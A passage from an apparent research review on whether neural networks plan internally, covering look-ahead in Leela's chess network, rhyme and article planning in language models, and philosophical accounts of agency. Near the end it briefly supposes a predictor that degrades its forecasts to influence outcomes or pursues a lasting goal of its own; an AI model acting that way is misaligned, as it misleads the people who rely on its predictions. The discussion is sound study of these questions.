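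The look-ahead still seemed to work. Probes identified the player's second move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones, and patching gave a similar pattern in both. But the late layers shifted probability towards safer moves. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68%. When the researchers adjusted a late layer to put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same adjustment but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

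The researchers also ran Leela's search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1% of its tries went to the winning move. The network therefore predicted the search badly in these positions. But the network's final layer makes it much stronger overall, raising its rating from 1670 to 2268 in a tournament between the layers. A preference for safety probably improves its predictions in ordinary games, where most sacrifices fail, but worsens them in puzzles that people chose because a sacrifice works.

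Lin and colleagues describe a similar error in the newer network. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately, so a program that searched just one half-move ahead would have found it. The network gave the checkmating move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture a higher one. Switching off the feature recording a White pawn that had no part in the checkmate raised the checkmating move's probability to 90.6%.

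### Strong chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) also trained networks to match Stockfish's evaluations, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took positions from 10 million human games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. Their largest network learned to predict which of 128 ranges each estimate fell into. To play, it evaluates every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected chance of winning.

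The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference, including that people resign lost positions and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

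"Without search" means only that no program outside the network follows sequences of moves. The network itself might have learned a compressed search or a set of shortcuts, as with any amortised prediction. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer could carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. Jenner and colleagues point out that this network resembles Leela's in design and strength, so it might look ahead too.

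The playing method also runs the network once for every legal move, and a program outside the network then makes a small comparison of the results. Leela's policy network doesn't need this step. In a tournament that Monroe and colleagues held, a recent Leela network that played its top-rated move reached a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues, and the Leela network used less than 2% of the computation per move.

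### The limit set by a fixed number of layers

Leela's network runs the same 15 layers for every position, however difficult. A step that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. If the network needed two layers to work out each half-move, it could look at most seven half-moves ahead. More attention heads in each layer would let it consider more possibilities at once, but not follow a longer line.

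The actual limit is harder to calculate, because a network might recognise a familiar sequence, such as the smothered mate, in one step, and it also needs some layers to interpret the board and choose a move. But no network with a fixed number of layers can follow lines of unlimited length one move at a time. The evidence shows that Leela represents and uses some later moves, which is much less than a general search procedure that works at any depth.

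Leela's search program avoids this limit by running the network again on each new position, so it can look further ahead given more time. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, a search with 400 tries raised Leela's tournament rating from 2292 to 2858. By the Elo formula, the version with search would score about 96% against the network alone. Search also raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 99.6%.

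Networks with more layers don't always solve more puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers but the same number of parameters, and they solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of the puzzles. The deeper networks had narrower layers, so this result doesn't rule out depth as a limit on look-ahead.

We also can't infer how many moves ahead a layer looks from its position in the network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied an eight-layer version of Maia-3, which predicts human moves at a chosen rating. Litman switched off each attention head in turn, measured how much a move's score changed, and calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered. As the chosen rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average depth increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers for forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen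 at once.

The network may rely more on specialised heads in later layers when it predicts stronger players. This is a more likely explanation for the shift than longer look-ahead. Stronger players do plan further ahead, but the shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves, and it also occurred for quiet moves and blunders.

### Did predicting a planner cause the look-ahead?

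Leela's network shows that training a predictor on a planner's choices can produce look-ahead without anyone designing it, as the participants in the 2016 exchange had thought possible. The interventions also show that this network's accuracy on many difficult puzzles depends on its look-ahead, but not that a different network would need look-ahead to be equally accurate.

It is also unclear whether predicting a planner caused the look-ahead. Leela's search usually prefers good moves, so a network might learn to look ahead because that helps it find good moves, whether or not a planner chose them. The same layers also learn to predict the result of the game, which could encourage look-ahead too. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies that found planning inside networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Those networks learned from rewards and had no planner to predict, so look-ahead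 can develop without one.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train networks of the same design on the same positions and change only what they predict. One network would predict the search's choices, another the result of the game, and another the moves of a simple program that never looks ahead. The researchers would then repeat the patching and probing experiments on each. If only the network that predicted the search represented later moves, predicting a planner would be the likely cause. If the network that predicted results also represented them, the demands of chess would be enough to explain it.

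The test would be more informative with a planner that has an unusual goal, such as a program that searches for the quickest way to lose its own queen. A network that learned to predict this program's moves might represent the later moves of its plans, which would be hard to explain as a by-product of learning to play well.

Monroe and colleagues have trained networks of the same general design, some on search results and others on human moves, but the networks differ too much for a clean comparison. The Leela network has 191 million parameters and 15 layers, while the largest Maia-3 has 79 million parameters and 8 layers, and they learned from different games. Litman measured where Maia-3 does its computation, but not whether it represents later moves.

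Maia-3 would still be useful for a related test, because researchers can change the player rating without changing the network. They could give it a puzzle that beginners usually fail and probe for the winning player's second move at different ratings. If the probe detected that move even at a beginner's rating, while the network gave the first move a low probability, the network would be looking further ahead than the players it was predicting. If the probe detected the second move only at high ratings, the network would be adjusting its look-ahead to the player.

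## Forward planning inside language models

People often know how a sentence will end before they write it. A poet may pick a rhyme and then write a line that leads up to it, so a language model that anticipated the rhyme could predict the rest of the line more accurately. Researchers have looked for information about later words inside language models, much as they looked for later moves inside Leela. They often find it, but their results differ on how often it affects the words in between.

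### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a language model plans. In forward planning, an early internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to that word or concept.

For example, a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from naming the city, this is forward planning. It is backward planning only if the representation also helped produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital's name.

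Decoding a later word from a model's internal states is not enough to meet either condition. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which only requires adding 2 at each step. When the model has reached 2, a probe could predict the 6 from its internal state. But that state may represent only the number 2, and the probe may have learned to add 4.

Changing the state isn't a complete test either. If a researcher replaced the 2 with a 12, the model would write 14 and then 16. This would change a number two steps later, although nothing in the model had represented it in advance. The condition about backward planning excludes this case, because the 16 would play no part in producing the 14.

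### A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of both kinds of planning comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, as it completed a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

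The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and looking for a rhyme only at the end. To check, they trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million features like those Lin and colleagues used to study Leela, and traced which features influenced each word. They then changed the features in Haiku itself to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the trace.

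Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model much more likely to end the line with "habit". It also changed the words before the ending. The "rabbit" features had promoted "like", which sets up a comparison, and without them the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

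The researchers also added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at the line break while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit", and the model wrote a line that led to "green". The same change at any other token had no effect on the ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which fits the scene but doesn't rhyme. In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

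These experiments show that Haiku can plan a line around its last word, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not have planned the others, or the substitute network may have missed their features. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

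Anthropic has since reported similar planning in Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and more capable model. The researchers translated the model's internal states into ordinary sentences. Translations of states from before the end of a couplet described a plan to end it with "rabbit". This method only decodes the states, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments on Haiku unless changing the same states also changes the line.

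### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Rhymes are a demanding test, so Hanna and Ameisen began with a simpler one. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". To predict the article well, it has to anticipate the noun:

P(an) = Σ P(noun) × P(an | noun)

Suppose the writer's next noun is "accountant" with a probability of 70%, "bookkeeper" with 20% and "auditor" with 10%. The right forecast for "an" is then 80%, and the log loss is 0.22 if "an" comes next. A predictor that used only the overall frequency of "an", say 15% of articles, would have a loss of 1.90. Adding up the probabilities over nouns has the same form as the last step of inverse planning, which adds them up over goals.

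Hanna and Ameisen tested how well Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters choose between "a" and "an". The two smallest always chose "a", the more common article. Performance improved gradually with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Smaller models often failed even when they could work out the later word. In a related test on "is" and "are", they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

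The researchers again used features to find out how the successful models did this. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the planned noun lowered the probability of "an" where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five where it had been wrong raised that probability sharply, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because the models default to "a".

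Hanna and Ameisen found the same mechanism when the model chose "is" before "1". This counts against the objection that "an accountant" works like a single long word and so doesn't require planning, since nobody would treat "is 1" as a single word. They also tested whether the "accountant" features resemble the word "an" closely enough to promote it directly. When they froze all the other features, the effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through intermediate steps.

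This is backward planning, but over a distance of one word.

### Couplets in open models

Three studies published in 2026 looked for longer-range planning by having open models complete couplets. Their conclusions seem to conflict.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found planning in all of them. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight" and "-ing", and 105 first lines for each group. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they compared its average internal states at the end of the first lines:

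steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for "-ight" lines − average state for "-ing" lines)

They added this vector to the model's state at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. The model then wrote the second line without further intervention.

Steering at the last word worked in every model. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct rhyme without steering. The words before the rhyme often changed as well. Gemma-2-9B had continued one poem with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

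To test whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again with no line to rhyme with. All the models still chose a word from the original rhyme group more often than chance would predict, so the rest of the line must have made such words more likely. Steered lines favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured the original one.

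Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. Their largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, and when they steered it by replacing the features for one rhyme with those for another, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They count this as forward planning. To test for backward planning, they took the lines the model had written with and without steering, removed the last word from each, and had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have found the rhyme more easily there, but it did equally well with either line.

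Their traces suggest why. The larger models wrote most of the second line with little reference to the rhyme. Features that detect the approaching end of a line then became active and caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. A minority of couplets also involved features for a specific upcoming word. When the researchers activated these features during ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes built a short phrase around the word, such as "in the night".

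*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) looked for where language models store information about an upcoming rhyme. It studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Probes at the line break could predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later on average. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from how common each word is. The signal at the line break was stronger in larger models and was clear in the largest model of each family.

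Ma and Rui then used activation patching, the method that had revealed look-ahead in Leela. For example, they took the internal states from a prompt whose first line ended in "fear" and put them into a prompt whose first line ended in "fright". The table shows how often the model rhymed with the substituted word when they replaced the states in every layer at one token.

| Model | States replaced at the last word | States replaced at the line break |
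|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. In that model, replacing the state at the last word had a large effect in early layers but much less after about layer 30, where replacing the state at the line break had the larger effect. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% for a single layer, though the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 78% because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. In the other models, the effect at the line break was between 0% and 7%.

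Information can be decodable from a model's internal states but have little effect on its output. In both Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could decode the rhyme from the states at the line break, but changing those states made almost no difference to what the models wrote. The states may contain information about the rhyme only because they draw on the words just before the line break.

### Why the couplet studies disagree

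Most of the disagreement is about what to call the same finding. Ma and Rui found that changing the last word's states redirects the rhyme in most models, which Maar and colleagues count as successful forward planning. Ma and Rui use "planning site" only for places where the rhyme is causally active, and they mainly wanted to know whether the line break is one. Maar and colleagues also steered at the line break and found a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui agree about Gemma-3-27B and didn't test Gemma-2-9B.

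The two studies differ on backward planning because they tested it differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model could find the right rhyme only if the second line pointed towards it. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the model, which pushed it strongly towards the new rhyme whichever line it was completing. A model good at finding rhymes at the last moment might do equally well with both lines, even if one led up to the rhyme slightly better. Their test could therefore miss weak backward planning.

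Maar and colleagues' rhyming test could give a positive result even if the model didn't plan ahead. Many words ending in "-ight" concern light and darkness, so an average of the model's states for such words may carry some of that meaning as well as the sound. Steering with that average could then make the model write about a golden glow, which makes "light" a likely ending whether or not the model prepared a rhyme. Their tests on questions and answers are less open to this objection. In all 23 models, steering towards a different answer, such as "heart" instead of "eye", also shifted the preceding article from "an" towards "a". The sound of the answer therefore affected an earlier word, as it did in the Qwen-3 experiments.

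Ma and Rui recorded only whether the last word had the substituted rhyme, and their prompts supplied the first few words of the second line, so they didn't measure backward planning.

Haiku's features represented particular words, while the open models mostly represented a sound. No one has run all of these tests on the same model, so we can't tell how much of the contrast between Haiku and the open models comes from the models and how much from the methods.

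### A plan or a cue

Changing a model's state at the rhyme word may change only the word that the next line has to rhyme with. A poet asked to rhyme with "fear" instead of "fright" would end her line differently whether she had planned the ending in advance or made up the line as she went along. Steering at the rhyme word shows that the model uses that word, which any model that rhymes must do, but it doesn't on its own show that the model plans the ending.

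A change at the line break is better evidence, because the line break isn't part of the rhyme word. But the model may have copied the cue there. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing only what those heads carried changed the rhyme 57% of the time, nearly as often as replacing the whole state. So the state at the line break might encode the sound "-ight" but not a particular word to use.

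The lack of an effect at the line break doesn't prove that a model has no plan there, either. Later tokens can still attend directly to the original rhyme word, which may override the researchers' change. Maar and colleagues suggest that this is why steering at the line break was slightly weaker even in the two models where it worked.

The best way to separate a plan from a cue is to keep the cue fixed and change only the planned word. Lindsey and colleagues did this by suppressing "rabbit". The first line still ended in "grab it", but the model ended the second with "habit", which also rhymes, and changed the words leading up to it. Storing only the sound to be matched would not explain why the model dropped the comparison. None of the three studies of open models tests couplets as directly, although the features for phrases such as "in the night" come close.

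In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. In the four couplets they examined, these heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the next word. But the heads strongly affected the model's choice of words only at certain points, usually near the end of the line. This fits the process that Hanna and Ameisen traced in Qwen-3. It seems that these open models keep the required sound available and prepare for it over the last few words, whereas Haiku sometimes selects a word before the line begins.

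### Preparing for later tokens or reusing present work

In an earlier paper, *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked the more basic question of why a model's states should contain anything about later tokens. They proposed two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something to help with a later token, even though it is useless for the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and some of that happens to be useful later.

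Ordinary training allows pre-caching because the computation at later tokens can use the internal states of earlier ones. When the model predicts a later token badly, training adjusts the earlier computation as well as the later one. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary training with "myopic" training, which blocks those adjustments, so the computation at each token is trained only for the next prediction. The difference in loss between the two models measures how much pre-caching helps.

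Ordinary training did much better than myopic training on an artificial task where the model had to transform numbers as they arrived so that it could add up the results later. In one version, the error was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always guessing zero. Networks can therefore learn to prepare for later steps when a task requires it.

Pre-caching made little difference on ordinary text. A 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design had a log loss of 3.28 per token after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Pre-caching became more important as model size increased, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size Wu and colleagues tested.

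*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a much larger difference in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. Its version of myopic training blocked more of the adjustments, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The myopic models still learned simple grammar about as well as the ordinarily trained ones.

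Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma-2-2B, a larger model trained on general text. They identified the features that mainly affect the next prediction and those that mainly affect later ones. The features that mainly affect later predictions were less useful than the others for decoding later tokens. They should have been the most useful if the model prepares for later tokens in advance. This result supports the breadcrumbs explanation for much of what probes detect.

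Pre-caching also covers much more than planning. A model may record that the previous word was a name because a later step will use that information, without representing any future word. A large benefit from pre-caching therefore doesn't show that a model plans. Planning could also occur in the few places where it matters even if the measured benefit is small, because the benefit is averaged over every token, and most tokens don't depend on a choice of rhyme.

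"Myopic" has a narrower meaning here than in the discussion of pure predictors. A model that pre-caches computes information in advance for later tokens, but it can still give the best available probability at every token.

### Goals in code and events in stories

Two studies from late 2026 looked at larger models and at units longer than a word. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd et al., 2026) examines Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as it writes programs from a list of two to four subtasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. The researchers found 122 attention heads whose output represents the next subtask. They fed this output into a separate run of the model and had the model describe the operation. The description matched the code that came next about 60% of the time when the output was taken at the end of the preceding line, and more than 90% of the time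 when it was taken three tokens before the relevant code began. Another language model judged the matches and gave partial credit.

The representation also had a causal effect. When the researchers took it from a program in Python and inserted it into one in C++, the model carried out the same operation in up to 96% of cases, using different code. The representation therefore stands for an outcome that the model can reach in several ways, which makes it a good example of a goal representation. Whether the goal is the model's own is a separate question about agency.

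The prompt listed these subtasks in order, so the model didn't have to devise them. A transformer also can't carry an internal state forward indefinitely, because information moves up at least one layer each time one token reads from another, and this model has only 64 layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead rereads the list at each step, compares it with the code written so far, and works out what remains. When they changed what the 122 heads read from the list partway through a subtask, the model switched to a different one, which supports their proposal.

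This resembles the couplets, where attention heads keep attending to the word to be rhymed with. In both cases, the plan lasts because the model can keep referring back to the text, just as someone can predict a driver's turns by reading the route on her clipboard.

Stories are a harder case because the prompt may not contain a plan. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), Jung, Kim and colleagues had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". A language model identified 23,355 main events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. The team then tested whether probes could predict the labels of upcoming events from the story-writing models' internal states.

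For at least four events ahead, the probes did better than guesses based on how common each label was. But an observer can often tell where a story is heading from the text alone, so Jung and colleagues also trained predictors on summaries of the text so far, without access to the models' states. The probes clearly beat these predictors only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a score from 0 to 1. For later events, there is no good evidence that the models' states contained anything beyond what a reader could predict from the text.

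The researchers also tried to change the stories by steering the models. In OLMo-3.1-32B, steering towards or away from changes in relationships shifted the share of such events in the intended direction, but only at high strengths and with some loss of quality. The same method didn't control Gemma-4-31B, even though its next event was at least as easy to decode as OLMo's. The OLMo result doesn't show that the model had planned the events, because the researchers steered it at every token, which could have changed each event as the model reached it.

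### Whether models compare candidates

Look-ahead becomes search only when a system generates several candidates and compares them. Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, so it seems to generate more than one candidate. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one, the model used the other. But they didn't show that it works out a line for each word and picks the better one. It may just use whichever word is more strongly active.

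Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for alternatives statistically. They compressed groups of internal states into short codes and measured the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

The mutual information between two codes is zero if they are unrelated. It is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, if each code has two equally likely values and one always determines the other. Experiments on artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary text found that models retain information about correct continuations they don't produce. The models' internal states carried information further ahead in some tasks than in others.

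A model can retain such information without comparing the alternatives. For example, a model that represents which points on a map are connected has information about every route, including routes it never considers. The method also averages over many examples, so it can't show what happened when the model made a particular choice.

In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) had five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters list as many animals as possible. Like people, the models tended to name several related animals and then switch to another group. In four of the models, the researchers used the Jacobian lens to track candidates as they appeared and disappeared. This method, from Anthropic, finds the internal pattern that makes a model more likely to say a given word later.

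Representations of many animals were active at once in the models. As a model used up the active animals in its current group, it became more likely to switch to another group. The activity of labels such as "water" rose before a model began listing sea animals. Steering with these patterns of activity could make the models switch to a chosen group. This is good evidence that the models keep several candidates available and that these candidates affect what they list next.

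It is a search through memory, though, unlike Stockfish's. Naming a shark before a dog has no consequences to work out, and the model doesn't need to decide which order is better. None of these studies shows a language model internally following several continuations, evaluating where each leads and choosing between them. The evidence therefore supports look-ahead, with several possible words active in some cases, but not this kind of search.

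### What holds in base models

Many of these results come from models with further training, which may have contributed to the planning. This applies to Haiku, the main Qwen-3 experiments, and the studies of code, stories and lists of animals. Ma and Rui don't specify which versions of their models they used.

Maar and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on base models. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of every model except Qwen3-32B, which had no public base version. In the base models, steering at the last word and the test with the first line removed both gave positive results, and steering changed the article before an answer. Steering at the line break also worked in the base versions of Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. The effects were generally weaker in base models, which also rhymed less reliably. This matches what Nainani and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B.

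Predictive training alone can therefore produce forward planning and some backward planning over short distances. The clearest case of planning a whole line comes from Haiku and has no base-model equivalent.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why purely predictive training might produce little long-range planning. During that training, the model always continues from the real text. If it fails to anticipate "accountant" and gives "an" a low probability, it is penalized for that token, but it still receives "an" as its next input, which makes the noun easier to predict. A model that continues from its own output gets no such correction. If it writes "a", it must then use a different noun or make a grammatical error. Reinforcement learning trains models on their own output, so a badly prepared line or sentence can lower their reward, which may encourage more planning.

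## When internal planning makes a predictor an agent

A researcher who finds a planner inside a predictor may be tempted to call the predictor an agent. The reasoning would be:

1. The predictor contains a planner.
2. A planner selects steps for their effect on a goal.
3. So the predictor selects its outputs for their effect on that goal, which makes it an agent.

This needs a further premise, that the planner's goal governs what the whole system does. That is false of Matilda, because its Stockfish component searches for winning moves but its output depends on which moves people are likely to play. When Stockfish plays a game itself, the premise is true, because it plays whichever move its search rates best. The planner is the same in both cases, so whether the premise holds depends on how the rest of the system uses the planner's results.

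### What accounts of agency require besides planning

Researchers don't agree on what an agent is. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, gives the example of a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. Control theorists see it as a minimal agent that corrects errors, while cognitive scientists might deny that it is an agent because it has no memory or explicit goals.

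In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) bases his account of belief and desire on prediction. An observer takes the intentional stance by treating a system as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. If this reliably predicts a wide range of the system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires. A chess computer qualifies, and Dennett treats even a thermostat as a very simple case. A lectern doesn't qualify, because we can already predict that it will stay put without attributing a desire to do so. The account requires no particular machinery, so containing a planner is neither necessary nor sufficient for having beliefs and desires.

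*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies a similar idea by measuring how much better than random guessing an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is on the right. If the mouse goes right 90% of the time, the best forecast that assumes it is seeking the cheese has an average log loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.37. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes right scores 0.69.

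Awkwardly, this kind of measure assigns a perfect predictor of a chess player the same directedness towards winning as the player, if the predictor's probabilities count as choices of moves, because the predictor and the player's policy are the same function. If the forecasts themselves count as the predictor's behaviour, an observer would predict Matilda's output well by assuming that it aims at accuracy, but badly by assuming that it aims to win.

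Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look at how behaviour would change. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on ice goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and otherwise on the left. The probabilities of reaching it are

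choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choosing left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If the cheese is usually on the left instead, the two figures swap, and a mouse that learns of the change will start choosing left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

A thermostat fails this test too. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep operating as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that for most networks trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is likewise an agent, but the finished network generally isn't, because it no longer adapts. By the same reasoning, a text predictor and its training process together form an agent whose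 goal is low log loss, while the finished predictor usually isn't one. Language models are a difficult case because they can respond to a change described in the prompt without retraining.

The philosopher Michael Bratman's account is about commitment. In a footnote to *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) distinguishes a plan, as an abstract structure, from the state of having a plan. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, build this distinction into a design for an artificial agent. The agent stores its recipes for achieving things separately from the plans it has adopted. Once it adopts a plan to buy a book, it has to work out how to get to the shop, and it stops considering options that would prevent the trip. Its time to think is limited, so it doesn't keep reopening the decision, but an important enough surprise can make it reconsider.

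A predictor that works out someone's plan has something like a recipe, but to have an intention it would also need to adopt the plan and let it constrain what it does next. Intentions also have to be consistent in a way that forecasts don't. Bratman points out that a person can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing there is time for only one, but can't rationally intend both. A forecast can assign 60% probability to a queen move and 30% to a rook move even though only one can happen.

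A language model on its own has no store of adopted plans that lasts from one text to the next, but programmers can add one. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes "language agents", which combine a language model with files that record beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. The system reads these files when choosing an action, so a plan it wrote earlier can guide its later actions. On Bratman's account, the combined system is a much better candidate for agency than the language model alone.

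Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any test can settle such questions, because they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour may fit all three. Researchers who look for goals inside a network usually train a classifier on examples they have already labelled as goal-directed, so its results reflect their assumptions.

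They are right about how goals are described, but an observer often doesn't need the exact description. There is a fact about whether a predictor becomes less accurate whenever a certain outcome is at stake, even if its goal can be described in several ways. Dennett defends his own account similarly, arguing that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it predicts is objective.

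### Three goals a planner could serve

A planner inside a predictor might serve a goal that the predictor attributes to someone else. To predict what a delivery driver on her way to a shop will do, the planner works out how to get there. If the predictor receives information that she is going to the bank instead, the planner works out a route to the bank. Her goal affects the output only through the forecast of what she will do, so it doesn't make her arrival a goal of the predictor.

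The planner might instead be used to make the prediction more accurate. In Taylor's weather example, a network chooses which simulations to run according to how much they improve the forecast. It selects computations for their effect on a goal, so it is an agent by the provisional definition, but only with respect to its own computing. It could be very good at this without preferring one kind of weather to another. A predictor that also gave worse forecasts now to make later ones easier would be an agent in a fuller sense, because it would be trying to influence what it predicts.

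Finally, the system might use the planner to pursue a lasting goal of its own. Its outputs would then favour some outcome regardless of whom it was predicting, even when this made its predictions less accurate. Such a system would be an agent on Bratman's account if it stuck to its plans, and on Kenton and colleagues' account if it changed its outputs when their effects changed.

How lasting the goal has to be is disputed. In *Context dependent consequentialism*, Gillen argues that high capability implies long-term goals that stay the same across contexts, and mattmacdermott finds key steps of the argument shaky. For a predictor, variation between contexts is evidence about whose goal it is. If a language model's text is directed towards revenge in one story and forgiveness in the next, the goals probably belong to the characters. If its text leans towards the same outcome across unrelated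 documents, and the training text doesn't, the goal is more likely to be the model's.

### An inverse planner and a chess network

The inverse planner that predicted the walker's route to a café is not an agent on any of these accounts. It runs its planner once for each café and averages the results, so neither café governs its output. It also doesn't commit to either plan. The intentional stance adds little to predicting its output, because anyone can calculate that output from a few formulas.

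The inverse planner fails Kenton and colleagues' test, even though its forecast changed when workmen closed a street. The closure changed the effect of the walker's steps, so the new forecast shows only that the model treats the walker as an agent. To test the predictor itself, a researcher would have to change the effects of its forecasts. If every forecast above 0.5 set off a loud alarm, the formulas would still give the same numbers, because they have no term for what a forecast causes.

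An engineer could easily turn this predictor into an agent by fixing the goal as café A and using the step the planner selects to control a robot's wheels. The planning code would stay the same, but its goal would now determine what the system did. If someone then closed a street on its route and updated the map, the robot would take another route.

The accounts differ on whether Leela's chess network is an agent. If a program always plays the network's top-rated move, an opponent can predict its moves fairly well by assuming that it wants to win, so the program counts as an agent on Dennett's account. That assumption fails in the puzzles where the network's middle layers identify a winning sacrifice but its final output favors another move. Dennett allows for some irrationality, and an observer might predict these moves better by assuming that the program wants to win but is too cautious.

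The finished network is not an agent on Kenton and colleagues' account, because if the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, it would keep choosing the same moves until someone retrained it. It also doesn't fit Bratman's account, because it works out each move afresh and doesn't store a plan that it could stick to or abandon.

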